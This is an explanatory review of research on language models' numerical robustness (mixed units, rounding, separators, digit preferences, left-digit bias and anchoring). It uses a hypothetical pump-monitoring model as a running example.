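The low figure for Q in close comparisons is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. Because the fit covered the whole range of Q, it would score poorly in this narrow band even for a model that was always right and equally confident each time. The last row is stronger evidence. Which numeral was larger and which unit was larger were enough to predict most of the variation in the model's preferences, including in cases where those two facts cannot determine the answer. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. For lengths that mixed metric and imperial units, these two facts predicted none of the variation in close comparisons, although a much larger set of cues explained 64% of it.

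Sasaki and colleagues also edited the model's activations. They trained a method to find the parts that correspond to each bracket, replaced those parts with ones from other prompts, and predicted the new answer by adding the two replacement brackets. In four layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's answer matched the prediction between 88% and 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Edits based on the two quantities' sizes on a common scale worked less well. These results support the idea that the model handles numerals and units separately, but they don't show that it handles them roughly, because the prediction used the exact brackets. The researchers also note that their methods cannot single out one mechanism.

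### The pump's limit in other forms

Suppose the prompt gives the pump's limit as 80 °C and the reading arrives in one of the forms below. "Thousand degrees" is an unlikely unit for a thermometer, but it differs from degrees by a factor of 1,000, just as kilopascals differ from pascals.

| Reading | Value | Numeral bracket | Unit bracket | Q | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.95 °C | 79.95 °C | −0.0003 | 0 | −0.0003 | Continue |
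| 0.0799 thousand °C | 79.9 °C | −3.0005 | 3 | −0.0005 | Continue |
| 0.0801 thousand °C | 80.1 °C | −2.9995 | 3 | 0.0005 | Shut down |
| 0.5 thousand °C | 500 °C | −2.2041 | 3 | 0.7959 | Shut down |

For 79.95 °C the units match, so the sign of the numeral bracket alone gives the right answer. For both 0.0799 and 0.0801 thousand degrees, the numeral bracket is negative and the unit bracket is positive. A model that used only the signs would therefore give the same answer for both readings and get one wrong. Which one it got wrong would depend on whether it gave more weight to numerals or to units, not on the temperature.

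Such a model would also treat 500 °C the same way. The real models should do better there, since they were accurate on pairs that far apart. But on this scale, the band that Sasaki and colleagues count as close runs from about 50 to 127 °C for a limit of 80 °C, which includes most temperatures the bearing is likely to reach.

The units in this study differ only by a multiplying factor. Fahrenheit and Celsius also have different zeros, so comparing a reading of 170 °F with a limit of 80 °C would require an extra step that the study did not test.

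### What activations contain and what models answer

Scientific notation raises a similar difficulty, because 5.7 × 10² has to become 570 before its digits line up with those of 580. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested nine models on 1,600 such comparisons, after showing each model one solved example. The seven open models, all with seven or eight billion parameters, got between 50% and 70% right, while GPT-4.1 got 94%. Guessing would give 50%.

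Some of the small models answered without comparing the numbers. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position, first or second, as the correct number in the solved example. Its answers switched when the researchers swapped the order in the example.

Linear probes trained on the same seven models' activations at the end of the question did far better, identifying the larger number between 93.5% and 98.9% of the time. These probes detect the result of a comparison. The paper's other probes estimate the size of a single number, with a typical error of 2.3% in the best case, or nearly two degrees at the pump's limit. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the single-number probes' estimates was no better than guessing, while the comparison probes for four of the models were much more accurate. The models therefore seem to work out which number is larger but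 often fail to give that answer.

The gap partly reflects an uneven contest, as the probes learnt from 8,000 labelled comparisons and the models saw one. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same training data, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%. They then repeated this with an added penalty for errors by a probe attached near the end of the model:

loss = answer loss + 0.02 × probe loss.

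This raised the average to 94.8%. Mistral-7B rose from 95.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 99.3%, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 96.4% to 95.8%. Training on the probe's signal helps, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement.

Close numbers remained hard for models without this training. When two numbers were within about 7% of each other, the small models stayed near chance even with five solved examples, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version scored 75% to 85%. Readings from about 75 to 86 fall within 7% of a limit of 80.

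According to a footnote, models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Sandoval's result, since both papers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The results may differ because randomly chosen numbers rarely have the same whole-number part but different numbers of decimal places, so an ordinary test could miss the 9.11 error.

### Recent frontier and reasoning models

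Leading models from 2026 appear to correctly identify 9.9 as larger than 9.11, a familiar test. In Opper's *Which number is larger?*, an informal poll by an AI company, 41 of 48 answers were correct, including those from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the seven wrong answers came from older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 Nano. The poll has only one answer per entry, so it cannot give error rates, and the example is so well known that a model may have learnt that specific answer.

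Written working does not guarantee a correct answer. In the poll, GLM 4.7 Flash rewrote the numbers as 9.110 and 9.900, which should have made the comparison easy, but then stated that both had a 1 in the tenths place and chose 9.11.

Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, is more pessimistic and lists misjudging 9.11 against 9.9 among the errors that state-of-the-art models frequently make. The poll is weak evidence, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models Ni evaluated, do not often make this error. Ni's tests suggest that the remaining errors involve long numbers. When comparing decimals, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at least 90% accurate on much longer numbers than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did. Sensor readings are usually short, so these errors may matter little for the pump.

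When numbers were long, extended reasoning raised Gemini 3's accuracy by about 9 percentage points on a group of tasks that included comparison, rounding and converting formats, and by 29 points on arithmetic and digit operations. But it used 21 times as many tokens per request, and overall accuracy on numbers of ordinary length fell from 92.5% to 86.4%. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored only 26% on a set of school-level word problems, which suggests that the set-up or the marking may have affected Ni's results.

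For mixed units, the evidence on reasoning models is a handful of examples. In one from Sasaki and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm by converting the first to 45.97 mm, and it answered correctly. Models without written reasoning did not seem to use this exact method. On easy pairs, Qwen3-4B-Thinking sometimes just stated that one quantity was far larger. Sasaki and colleagues did not measure how often the reasoning model was right, and neither they nor Ni tested a frontier model on readings just above and just below a limit given in another unit.

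## How far does rewriting a number, or changing its last digit, move the output?

No published study appears to have changed only the low-order digits of a number in a prompt and counted how often a language model's decision changed, whether the decision was about sensors, safety or anything else. Research on other subjects could still contain a relevant comparison, especially where small changes to numbers are common, such as studies of price endings or of applicants just above and below a cut-off.

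Some experiments change single digits inside a model instead. Huang and Liu edited one component in a late layer of Qwen3-4B and changed the number it chose from 17 to 15, on a prompt they selected because it showed the effect. Only two of their prompts gave both numbers more than a 1% chance, so the effect may be rare. Levy and Geva edited Llama's circular representations of digits. Their edits to the tens digit produced the intended number in 10% of cases, slightly less often than their edits to the units digit. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing Mistral-7B's activations at the last digit had an unexpectedly large effect in early layers, which they could not explain.

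In all of these experiments the model had to write a number, whereas the pump model has to choose an action. Among studies that edited the prompt itself, the closest one removed digits from the inputs and measured the model's predictions.

### Cutting five decimals from every number

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested how well language models can learn a numerical relationship from examples. They generated each target value Y from ten inputs:

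Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₁₀X₁₀ + ε

The coefficients β were fixed numbers between 0 and 1, and ε was random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 or, in separate runs, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Because the data were synthetic, no model could have seen them in training.

The prompt listed the inputs and targets of some example points, then asked for the target of a new point. GPT-4o-mini received 10, 20 or 500 examples in this way. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of it (trained it further) on 4,000 points. They tested every version on the same 1,000 new points, and then repeated the tests after making five changes that should not matter:

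- renaming the variables from "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable", and so on
- shuffling the order of the variables
- rounding every number from 15 decimals to 10
- replacing the sentences with JSON, a structured data format
- reversing the order of the examples or, for the fine-tuned version, changing the order of the training data.

They measured accuracy by the *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average distance between a prediction and the true value. The sensitivity to a change is

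sensitivity = |MAE before − MAE after| / MAE before × 100%.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity with normally distributed inputs.

| Version | 15 decimals to 10 | New variable names | New variable order | JSON format | New example order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 1.64% | 26.06% | 3.46% | 5.70% | 34.00% |
| 20 examples | 5.74% | 28.00% | 0.08% | 7.86% | 25.87% |
| 500 examples | 0.26% | 29.47% | 11.68% | 5.78% | 9.77% |
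| Fine-tuned | 0.07% | 2.19% | 0.07% | 23.78% | 5.12% |

Rounding changed the average error by between 0.07% and 5.74%, much less than renaming the variables did. Variable names and example order had even larger effects with exponentially distributed inputs, at least when the prompt contained few examples.

| Version | New variable names | New variable order | New example order |
|---|---|---|---|
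| 10 examples | 82.06% | 1.37% | 69.19% |
| 20 examples | 39.68% | 8.64% | 32.05% |
| 500 examples | 5.76% | 10.53% | 1.95% |

For the fine-tuned version, new names changed the error on these inputs by 2.39%, and a new variable order changed it by 3.18%. The 69.19% in the table is the increase in GPT-4o-mini's error, from 0.87 to 1.48, after ten examples were reversed. Always guessing the average target would have given an error of 1.59, so the reversal removed most of the accuracy the model had gained from the examples.

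These percentages are hard to compare across rows because the starting errors differ. With normally distributed inputs, the error was about 0.93 with examples in the prompt and 0.12 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.08 for ordinary linear regression. The fine-tuned version's 23.78% for JSON is a change of only 0.03, while the 25.87% for reversing 20 examples is a change of 0.24. GPT-4o-mini was also bad at the task without fine-tuning, and its answers were probably partly guesses. Comparing 71.3 with 80.0 is a much easier task.

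### Average error and individual predictions

Like accuracy, the average error can stay the same even if every prediction changes. Suppose the true value is 5.0 for two points, and the model predicts 5.2 for one and 5.4 for the other. If rounding the inputs swaps these predictions, the average error is 0.3 before and after, and the sensitivity is zero. It is also zero if a single prediction moves from 5.3 to 4.7.

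The measure does put a lower limit on how far the predictions moved. For a point with true value y, let p be the prediction before the change and q the prediction after it. Then

| |p − y| − |q − y| | ≤ |p − q|.

Averaged over all points, the MAE therefore cannot change by more than the predictions move on average. For GPT-4o-mini with 20 examples and normally distributed inputs, the predictions moved by an average of at least 0.0574 × 0.9283, or about 0.053, when the inputs were rounded. But rounding to ten decimals changes each input by at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹. With ten inputs and coefficients no greater than 1, the target moved by at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the predictions moved on average at least about a hundred million times as far as the target.

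Some of this movement could be chance, because OpenAI's models don't always give the same answer twice, even on settings that minimise randomness. To check, Liu and colleagues reran the unchanged prompts and tested whether predictions for the same point differed more after a change than after a rerun. When GPT-4o-mini had examples in its prompt, rounding changed predictions more than a rerun did in every setting (p < 0.001), including the one with 500 examples, where the average error moved by only 0.26%. In the fine-tuned version, rounding had no clear effect for normally distributed inputs (p = 0.064), but it did have one for exponentially distributed inputs.

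Liu and colleagues did not measure decisions, but a rough calculation shows what such movements could do to them. If a system acted whenever the prediction exceeded some limit, its decision would flip only when the predictions before and after rounding fell on opposite sides of that limit. For small movements,

flip rate ≈ (density of predictions at the limit) × (average movement).

The true values have a standard deviation of about 1.9. If the predictions had the same spread and the limit were in the middle of them, an average movement of 0.053 would flip about 1% of decisions. Fewer would flip if the limit were further from the middle.

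### Is this an effect of the last digits?

Rounding from 15 decimals to 10 also makes every number shorter. If GPT-4o-mini groups digits in threes, as GPT-4o does, the decimals of each number shrink from five tokens to four, and a prompt with 500 examples loses about 5,000 tokens. The predictions may have changed because the prompt was shorter, regardless of which digits were removed. Replacing only the fifteenth decimal with a different digit would have kept the length constant and isolated the effect of the last digit.

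A model can be sensitive to rounding without reading numbers as strings of digits, which is another reason for caution. TabPFN, a model built for tables of data, receives numbers in a table instead of as text. Rounding still changed its average error by 0.75% to 1.60%, depending on how many examples it had, in tests repeated on 100 simulated data sets. It is unclear why.

In Llama-3-8B, rounding changed the average error more than renaming the variables did, by 6.38% against 2.82% with 10 examples and 5.49% against 0.80% with 20. Llama gave identical predictions when the researchers reran a prompt, so chance cannot explain these differences. To look for a cause, they measured Llama's attention, which was higher for the first and last examples in the list and the first and last variables in each example. That could explain why order matters, but it has no obvious connection to rounding.

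Telling a model to ignore an irrelevant feature may not help much. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that the examples were in no particular order. With ten examples, this reduced the effect of reversing them from 69% to 44%, but with 500 examples the effect grew from 2% to 9%. It is therefore doubtful that telling a pump model to disregard the last digit would work, though nobody seems to have tried it. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B both date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

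### Unfamiliar separators

Unlike rounding, which changes a number's value very slightly, using a different separator shouldn't change it at all. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 336 arithmetic problems, with the numbers written in six formats used in different parts of the world. The four large models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

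The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a problem adds to the log-odds of a correct answer when the other features stay the same. The last column of the table applies their estimates to a hypothetical model that gets 95% of problems right in the US format.

| Thousands separator | Decimal marker | Example | Change in log-odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
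| Comma | Point | 922,436.38 | 0 | 95% |
| Thin space | Point | 922 436.38 | −0.991 | 88% |
| Apostrophe | Comma | 922'436,38 | −1.278 | 84% |
| Comma, Indian grouping | Point | 9,22,436.38 | −1.342 | 83% |
| Thin space | Comma | 922 436,38 | −1.460 | 82% |
| Point | Comma | 922.436,38 | −2.259 | 66% |

The two formats with thin spaces differ only in the decimal marker. Changing the decimal point to a comma multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(−0.469), or about 0.63. This is the most relevant comparison for a temperature such as 71,3 °C, which is too short to need a thousands separator.

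These estimates probably overstate the problem for the pump. They average over several kinds of prompt, most of which required the model to write its answer in the same format as the question, and a model that answers "continue" or "shut down" doesn't have to do that. When the researchers accepted answers in any format, most of the large models were somewhat less accurate on unfamiliar formats but largely handled them like plain numbers.

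Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and did badly on formatted numbers even when it could answer in any format. Reddy and colleagues suggest that its tokenizer contributed, because Gemini was the only one of the four large models with a separate token for every digit. But the tokenizer is unlikely to be the main reason, because Qwen3-4B also has one token per digit, and its best results were the highest among the small models and comparable to those of large ones.

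Solved examples in the prompt helped a great deal. When the model had to copy the format, adding two examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%. The regression shows how large this effect is:

| Prompt | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Answer in the question's format | −0.793 |
| The same, with the separators named | −0.075 |
| The same, with two solved examples | +1.694 |

Reddy and colleagues' estimates suggest that a hint naming the separators helps, although they conclude that it makes no noticeable difference. Their figures appear to be relative to the easier prompt that accepts any format, so the hint removed nearly all of the penalty for having to copy a format. Compared with the same task without a hint, it roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, while the two examples multiplied them by about 12. Explaining the decimal comma in the pump's prompt may therefore be worthwhile, and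 a couple of sample readings would probably be better.

### When a separator makes the value ambiguous

The format with the lowest accuracy is also ambiguous. In the sum 922.436,38 + 4.359, the second number means four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine, but a reader used to the US format would take it as a little over four. The convention is clear from the first number, which contains both a point and a comma, but a single sensor reading often lacks that clue. "Pressure 1.250 kPa" could mean 1,250 kPa or 1.25 kPa, and a model that changes its answer when the separator changes may have adopted the other reading. This is an error only if the prompt makes the convention clear.

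Reddy and colleagues offer the related explanation that, in training data, groups of digits separated by points often come from IP addresses, which identify computers on a network and have nothing to do with arithmetic. A format's rarity does not fully explain the results. The apostrophe format was the least common in the samples of training text, at about 2% of the formatted numbers, yet three other formats reduced accuracy more.

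### Digits in other scripts

Writing the digits in another script had a much larger effect, lowering the large models' accuracy on the arithmetic problems by about 66% to 87% on average across 20 scripts. Yet the models could usually read the numbers. When they only had to convert a number to Western digits, their average accuracy ranged from 77% for Llama 3.3 70B to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The arithmetic prompts required an answer in the original script, so the models may have failed at the calculation, at writing the answer, or at both.

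Naming the script did not help. A list in the prompt that matched each digit with its Western equivalent helped the most, although a large gap remained for many scripts. These results suggest that a model can recover a number's value and still fail to use it in a task. The models often got every problem wrong in scripts such as Adlam or Osmanya, but few industrial sensors report in such scripts, so the decimal comma is the more practical concern.

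### Irrelevant numbers elsewhere in the prompt

A prompt can also contain numbers that have nothing to do with the decision. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding such numbers to math problems. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs, and increases its value by 150%. The researchers added one of two sentences that don't affect his profit, either "He keeps running to exercise" or "He runs 60 meters each sprint".

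They gave 13 models problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. To each problem they added between one sentence and twice as many sentences as the original contained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original | One sentence without numbers | One sentence with numbers | Most sentences without numbers | Most sentences with numbers |
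|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.41 | 97.04 | 95.74 | 96.74 | 93.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.19 | 96.46 | 95.15 | 95.50 | 94.05 |
| GPT-4o | 96.28 | 96.06 | 94.31 | 95.22 | 92.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.09 | 94.01 | 84.46 | 90.21 | 67.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.98 | 68.84 | 61.63 | 66.34 | 48.29 |
| gemma-2-2b | 63.53 | 55.42 | 47.46 | 39.58 | 11.98 |

Adding one sentence without numbers lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while adding one with numbers lowered it by 9.63 points. For o3, the corresponding drops were 0.37 and 1.67 points. The largest drop was 51.55 points, for gemma-2-2b with the most numerical sentences added.

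On AIME25, a set of harder competition problems, a single numerical sentence lowered o3's score from 88.67% to 87.33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 86.67% to 86.00%. The scores move in steps of two thirds of a point, which suggests about 150 answers per condition. If so, o3 lost two correct answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one, which could easily be chance.

Numbers may not be the only cause of the larger drops. The sentences without numbers were 20 factual statements on subjects such as history and chemistry, written with help from GPT-4. The sentences with numbers came from other GSM8K problems, so they sound like part of a word problem, which could make a model more likely to use them. A cleaner comparison would remove only the number and keep the rest of the sentence the same.

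In one example from o3, the problem asks how many ruined castles in Scotland are unmanned, and the added sentences describe a payment plan and four people who have paintball guns. The sentence about the guns contains no numeral, even though it belongs to the condition with numbers. o3 worked out the correct number of castles, then calculated the total cost of the payment plan and counted the guns. It seems to have treated the extra sentences as further questions to answer, which is a different problem from being misled by a digit.

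### Adding a number and altering one

Adding an irrelevant number tests whether a model can select the right number to use. For example, the pump's prompt could mention that the operator has worked there for 12 years. A model that compared 12 with the limit, instead of 71.3, would make the kind of mistake that Sun and colleagues were looking for. Changing 71.3 to 71.4 tests how the model responds to a change in the relevant number itself. A model could ignore every irrelevant number and still favour "continue" when the bearing temperature ends in 7, so the large drops for small models can't be used to estimate how they would respond to a changed last digit.

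In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) turned word problems into templates, varied the numbers each problem depends on, and sorted the models' mistakes into calculation and reasoning errors. They found that models performed poorly on these variations and often got the arithmetic wrong.

New numbers in a word problem usually change the correct answer and can make the calculation harder, so a model that fails may simply be bad at arithmetic. Swapping a digit in a reading far from the pump's limit avoids this problem, because it changes neither the correct answer nor the difficulty of the comparison.

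## Do models favour some digits and round numbers over others?

A model may write some digits more readily than others, and it may also decide differently after reading some of them, but neither tendency implies the other. Suppose a model monitors a pump and chooses between "continue" and "shut down". If it wrote too many 1s, it would make mistakes in a maintenance report, but this need not affect its choice, because neither option contains a digit. It could also write every number correctly and still lean towards "continue" whenever a reading contained a 1.

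### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. *Benford's law* gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Benford's law says that in quantities that spread over several powers of ten, such as populations, about 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% begin with 9. A town of 100,000 people has to double before its population stops beginning with 1, but a town of 900,000 has to grow by only 11% before its population stops beginning with 9.

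Temperature readings from a bearing that stays between 60 and 79 °C don't follow Benford's law, because they all begin with 6 or 7. The law also predicts little bias in last digits, because the bias shrinks with each position. The second digit should be 0 in 12.0% of numbers and 9 in 8.5%, and for the third digit those shares are 10.2% and 9.8%.

### Small digits in models' answers

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, investigated whether models pick up this pattern from their training text. They counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text, and found frequencies close to Benford's law. They then gave models seven kinds of problem:

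- addition or subtraction
- multiplication
- division
- evaluating a function
- finding a root to the nearest whole number
- solving a linear equation
- continuing a sequence.

Each task had over 1,000 problems, and the correct answers contained every digit from 0 to 9 equally often. A model that got everything right would therefore write each digit 10% of the time.

All six models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and a model from the OLMo family) wrote too many small digits, especially 1. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were much too rare. When Mistral-7B's answer was wrong, the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small, and its distribution came close to Benford's law.

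The pattern in the wrong answers is weaker evidence of a digit preference than it seems. The researchers chose problems whose correct answers had evenly distributed digits, but the digits of the wrong answers can still be uneven. If a model multiplies where it should divide, its answer will tend to begin with a small digit, as ordinary numbers do.

In a simpler test, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a list. This objection doesn't apply there, because the model first had to identify that number, which requires no calculation. It was noticeably more accurate when the digit it had to produce was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9. For a list ending in 1.81 and 8.26, for example, it named 1.81 as the last term.

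These experiments show a preference in the digits models write, but that preference could still affect a decision if the model restates a reading before comparing it with the limit. In one example from Shao and colleagues, a model copied 14100 from an equation as 14110. If a pump model miscopied 81.3 as 71.3, it would answer "continue" when it should shut the pump down. In a digit-swap test, this would look like a response to reading an 8, even though the error occurred when the model wrote the number.

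### Where the preference arises, and an attempt to remove it

To find the source of the preference, the researchers converted the activations at each layer directly into probabilities for the next token. They looked for layers where the digits 1, 3 and 6 were equally likely, then tracked the probabilities of those digits through the rest of the network. The probability of 1 rose fastest in the last few layers. The digit preferences in those layers' activations closely matched the MLP output and had little relation to the attention output.

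An MLP contains thousands of *neurons*, each of which adds a small amount to the activations. Shao and colleagues scored how strongly each neuron favoured each digit. The digits' total scores had a correlation of 0.949 with their frequencies in the training text. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only ten digits and any two quantities that fall steadily from small digits to large ones will correlate strongly.

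They then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The table shows some of the results. Its column for newly wrong answers is the corrected answers minus the net change in accuracy.

| Model and task | Share of 1s before | Share of 1s after | Answers corrected | Answers newly wrong | Net change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
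| Llama 2 7B, functions | 16.26% | 11.23% | 1.36% | 1.13% | +0.23 |
| Mistral-7B, roots | 21.64% | 10.70% | 0.35% | 0.43% | −0.08 |
| Mistral-7B, sequences | 11.90% | 10.71% | 0.54% | 1.96% | −1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, equations | 15.85% | 14.13% | 5.05% | 4.37% | +0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B, functions | 13.66% | 12.42% | 1.69% | 2.09% | −0.40 |

The intervention reduced the share of 1s in every case but barely changed accuracy. Shao and colleagues see the corrected answers as evidence that the preference causes some errors. This is plausible in individual cases, such as one where the model had written −5241 instead of −5240. But the intervention made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected, and any disturbance to the network might correct a few answers by chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons would be a useful comparison. The researchers do not claim that the training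 text causes the preference. Showing that would require changing the text and training the model again.

### Round numbers in a counting test

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas. Models typically counted correctly up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

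Beyond these limits, many wrong answers were round numbers that had little to do with the true count. This is a preference in what the models write, and people also give round numbers when they guess. Other answers were wrong by a round amount, such as exactly 100. If a model answers 197 when the count is 297, its answer isn't a round number and the last digit is correct.

Errors of exactly 100 could arise while the model writes out a multi-digit number. To test this, Dai and Fan asked for the count in four formats: as an ordinary integer, in English words, as four digits separated by spaces, and as the last digit alone. Only seven of the nine model set-ups followed the instructions well enough to compare formats, and some of those failed to follow the spaced-digit format. Of the seven, only Gemini 3.7 Flash made errors of exactly 100.

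| Format | Wrong answers past the limit | Exactly 100 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | 47 | 32 |
| English words (such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297) | 62 | 31 |
| Spaced digits (such as "0 1 9 9" for 299) | 58 | 42 |

When asked for only the last digit, Gemini was right in 233 of 240 tests, on sequences of up to 479 items. In the ordinary format, 49 of its 56 answers past its limit had the right last digit, but only nine had the right full count.

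The missing hundred therefore doesn't come from writing the final answer, but it could still come from writing the reasoning before it, which had a median length of 1,800 tokens for Gemini. Gemma 4 26B, which answered immediately, made a similar but smaller error. Its most common wrong answer was exactly ten too low, in 11 of 49 errors with integers and 14 of 42 with words.

These results concern the numbers models produce, not how models respond to digits they read. They could matter for a pump if its shutdown rule depended on how many readings in a long log exceeded the limit, because a model could report a count with the correct last digit that was still wrong by a hundred.

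### Left-digit bias in people

*Left-digit bias* is the tendency, when reading a number, to judge it mainly by its leftmost digit, so that $4.99 seems much cheaper than $5.00. In *More Than a Penny's Worth*, Strulov-Shlain (2023) analysed sales of 3,500 products at 25 US chains and estimated that shoppers respond to a one-cent increase from a price ending in 99 as if it were an increase of more than twenty cents.

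Doctors may show the same bias when they consider a patient's age. In *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues (2020) studied US Medicare patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack within two weeks of their 80th birthday. Of those admitted before the birthday, 7.0% (308 of 4,426) had bypass surgery, compared with 5.3% (265 of 5,036) of those admitted after it. The difference was 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7).

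Clinical guidelines did not recommend less surgery from the age of 80. The two groups were similar in other respects, though Olenski and colleagues could not completely rule out other differences between them. They found no similar drop in surgery around the 77th to 79th or 81st to 83rd birthdays, so a few weeks of ageing can't explain the result. After adjustment, 19.8% of the patients who arrived after their 80th birthday died within 30 days, compared with 17.7% of the other group.

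The bias seems to depend on the situation. In *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, Shurtz (2022) found no evidence of it among Israeli primary-care doctors in ordinary appointments. But when the doctors saw unfamiliar patients who wanted immediate care, they were more likely to order basic tests for those who had just reached an age ending in zero.

### Would a model show left-digit bias?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of left-digit bias in a language model. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) provides the nearest evidence. It tested models that shop on a user's behalf and found that ratings, prices and sales nudges shifted their choices, sometimes by 90 percentage points or more. The corresponding effects among 30 human participants were between 5 and 10 points. The price effect isn't evidence of left-digit bias, because a lower price is a good reason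 to choose a product. A test for the bias would have to compare the effect of raising a price from $4.99 to $5.00 with that of raising it from $4.98 to $4.99.

A simple formula shows what the bias would mean for the pump. Suppose a model perceives a temperature as

perceived value = t + (1 − θ) × r

where t is the part that the first digit gives, r is the remainder, and θ is the share of the remainder that the model ignores. For 71.3 °C, t is 70 and r is 1.3. Applied to prices with θ = 0.2, the formula turns the step from $4.99 to $5.00 into about 21 cents, roughly in line with Strulov-Shlain's estimate. For the pump, the step from 79.9 to 80.0 would seem like 2.08 °C, while the step from 71.3 to 71.4 would seem like only 0.08 °C.

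Left-digit bias would therefore make most changes to the last digit matter slightly less. A digit-swap test at 71.3 °C would be unlikely to detect it, and one at 79.9 °C could not separate it from the effect of the pump's limit. Moving the limit to 85.0 °C would separate the two effects, because a biased model's margin would shift more between 79.9 and 80.0 than between 78.9 and 79.0.

### Anchoring on irrelevant numbers

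*Anchoring* is a shift in an estimate towards a number that a person has recently seen. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models for anchoring with 40 questions such as "What is the weight of a pelican (kg)?" They asked each question 100 times on its own and 100 times after a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114."

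They measured the effect by the average relative change in the answer:

R-Error = mean of |answer with anchor − answer without| / |answer without|

A question counted as anchored if the R-Error exceeded 0.2 and a paired t-test found a significant difference (p < 0.05).

| Model | Average R-Error | Questions counted as anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.623 | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.233 | 35.0% |
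| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.270 | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.114 | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.112 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.080 | 5.0% |

Larger models and those that reason in writing changed their answers less. Asking a model to think carefully did not help. With that instruction, the share of anchored questions rose from 29.0% to 34.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 35.0% to 37.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

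These figures probably overstate anchoring. The R-Error ignores direction, so an answer that moves away from 114 counts as much as one that moves towards it. It also includes randomness. If a model's answers to the same question follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 18% of the mean, two independent answers differ by about 20% on average without any anchor. Huang and colleagues discarded the most extreme answers, so the original spread would have to be somewhat larger to produce the same difference. The t-test guards against pure chance, but a small real shift with a lot of randomness could still pass both tests. The slot-machine sentence might also affect the answer for reasons unrelated to its number, and testing a version without the number would help to check this.

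Some other designs do record a direction. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) compares a high anchor with a low one and checks which way the model's expected answer moves. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters multiple-choice questions with one option that matched the anchor. They measured the difference in score between that option and the correct one, a measure similar to the margin in the pump example. They report that irrelevant numbers can shift these models' judgments. However, the models may simply favour an option that repeats a number they have just read, which cannot happen in the pump example because its options contain no numbers.

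The design of an experiment can also determine its result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested anchoring in 2,430 ways by combining nine models with different prompts, questions, anchors and rules for unusual answers. It measured anchoring with an index that is 0 when the anchor has no effect and typically between 0.3 and 0.6 in people. The results ranged from below 0, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. The paper presents this as a warning about selective reporting and takes no position on whether models show anchoring.

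Newer models can still respond strongly to a number presented as relevant. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), the prompt gave a false count of the errors in a passage, and models had to find the errors themselves. Understating the count significantly changed how many errors each of the six models reported. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models followed the supplied count closely, while two Gemini models reported too few errors whatever count they were given. This is an effect of reading a number, but trusting a number that describes the passage is more reasonable than letting a slot machine result influence an estimate of a pelican's weight.

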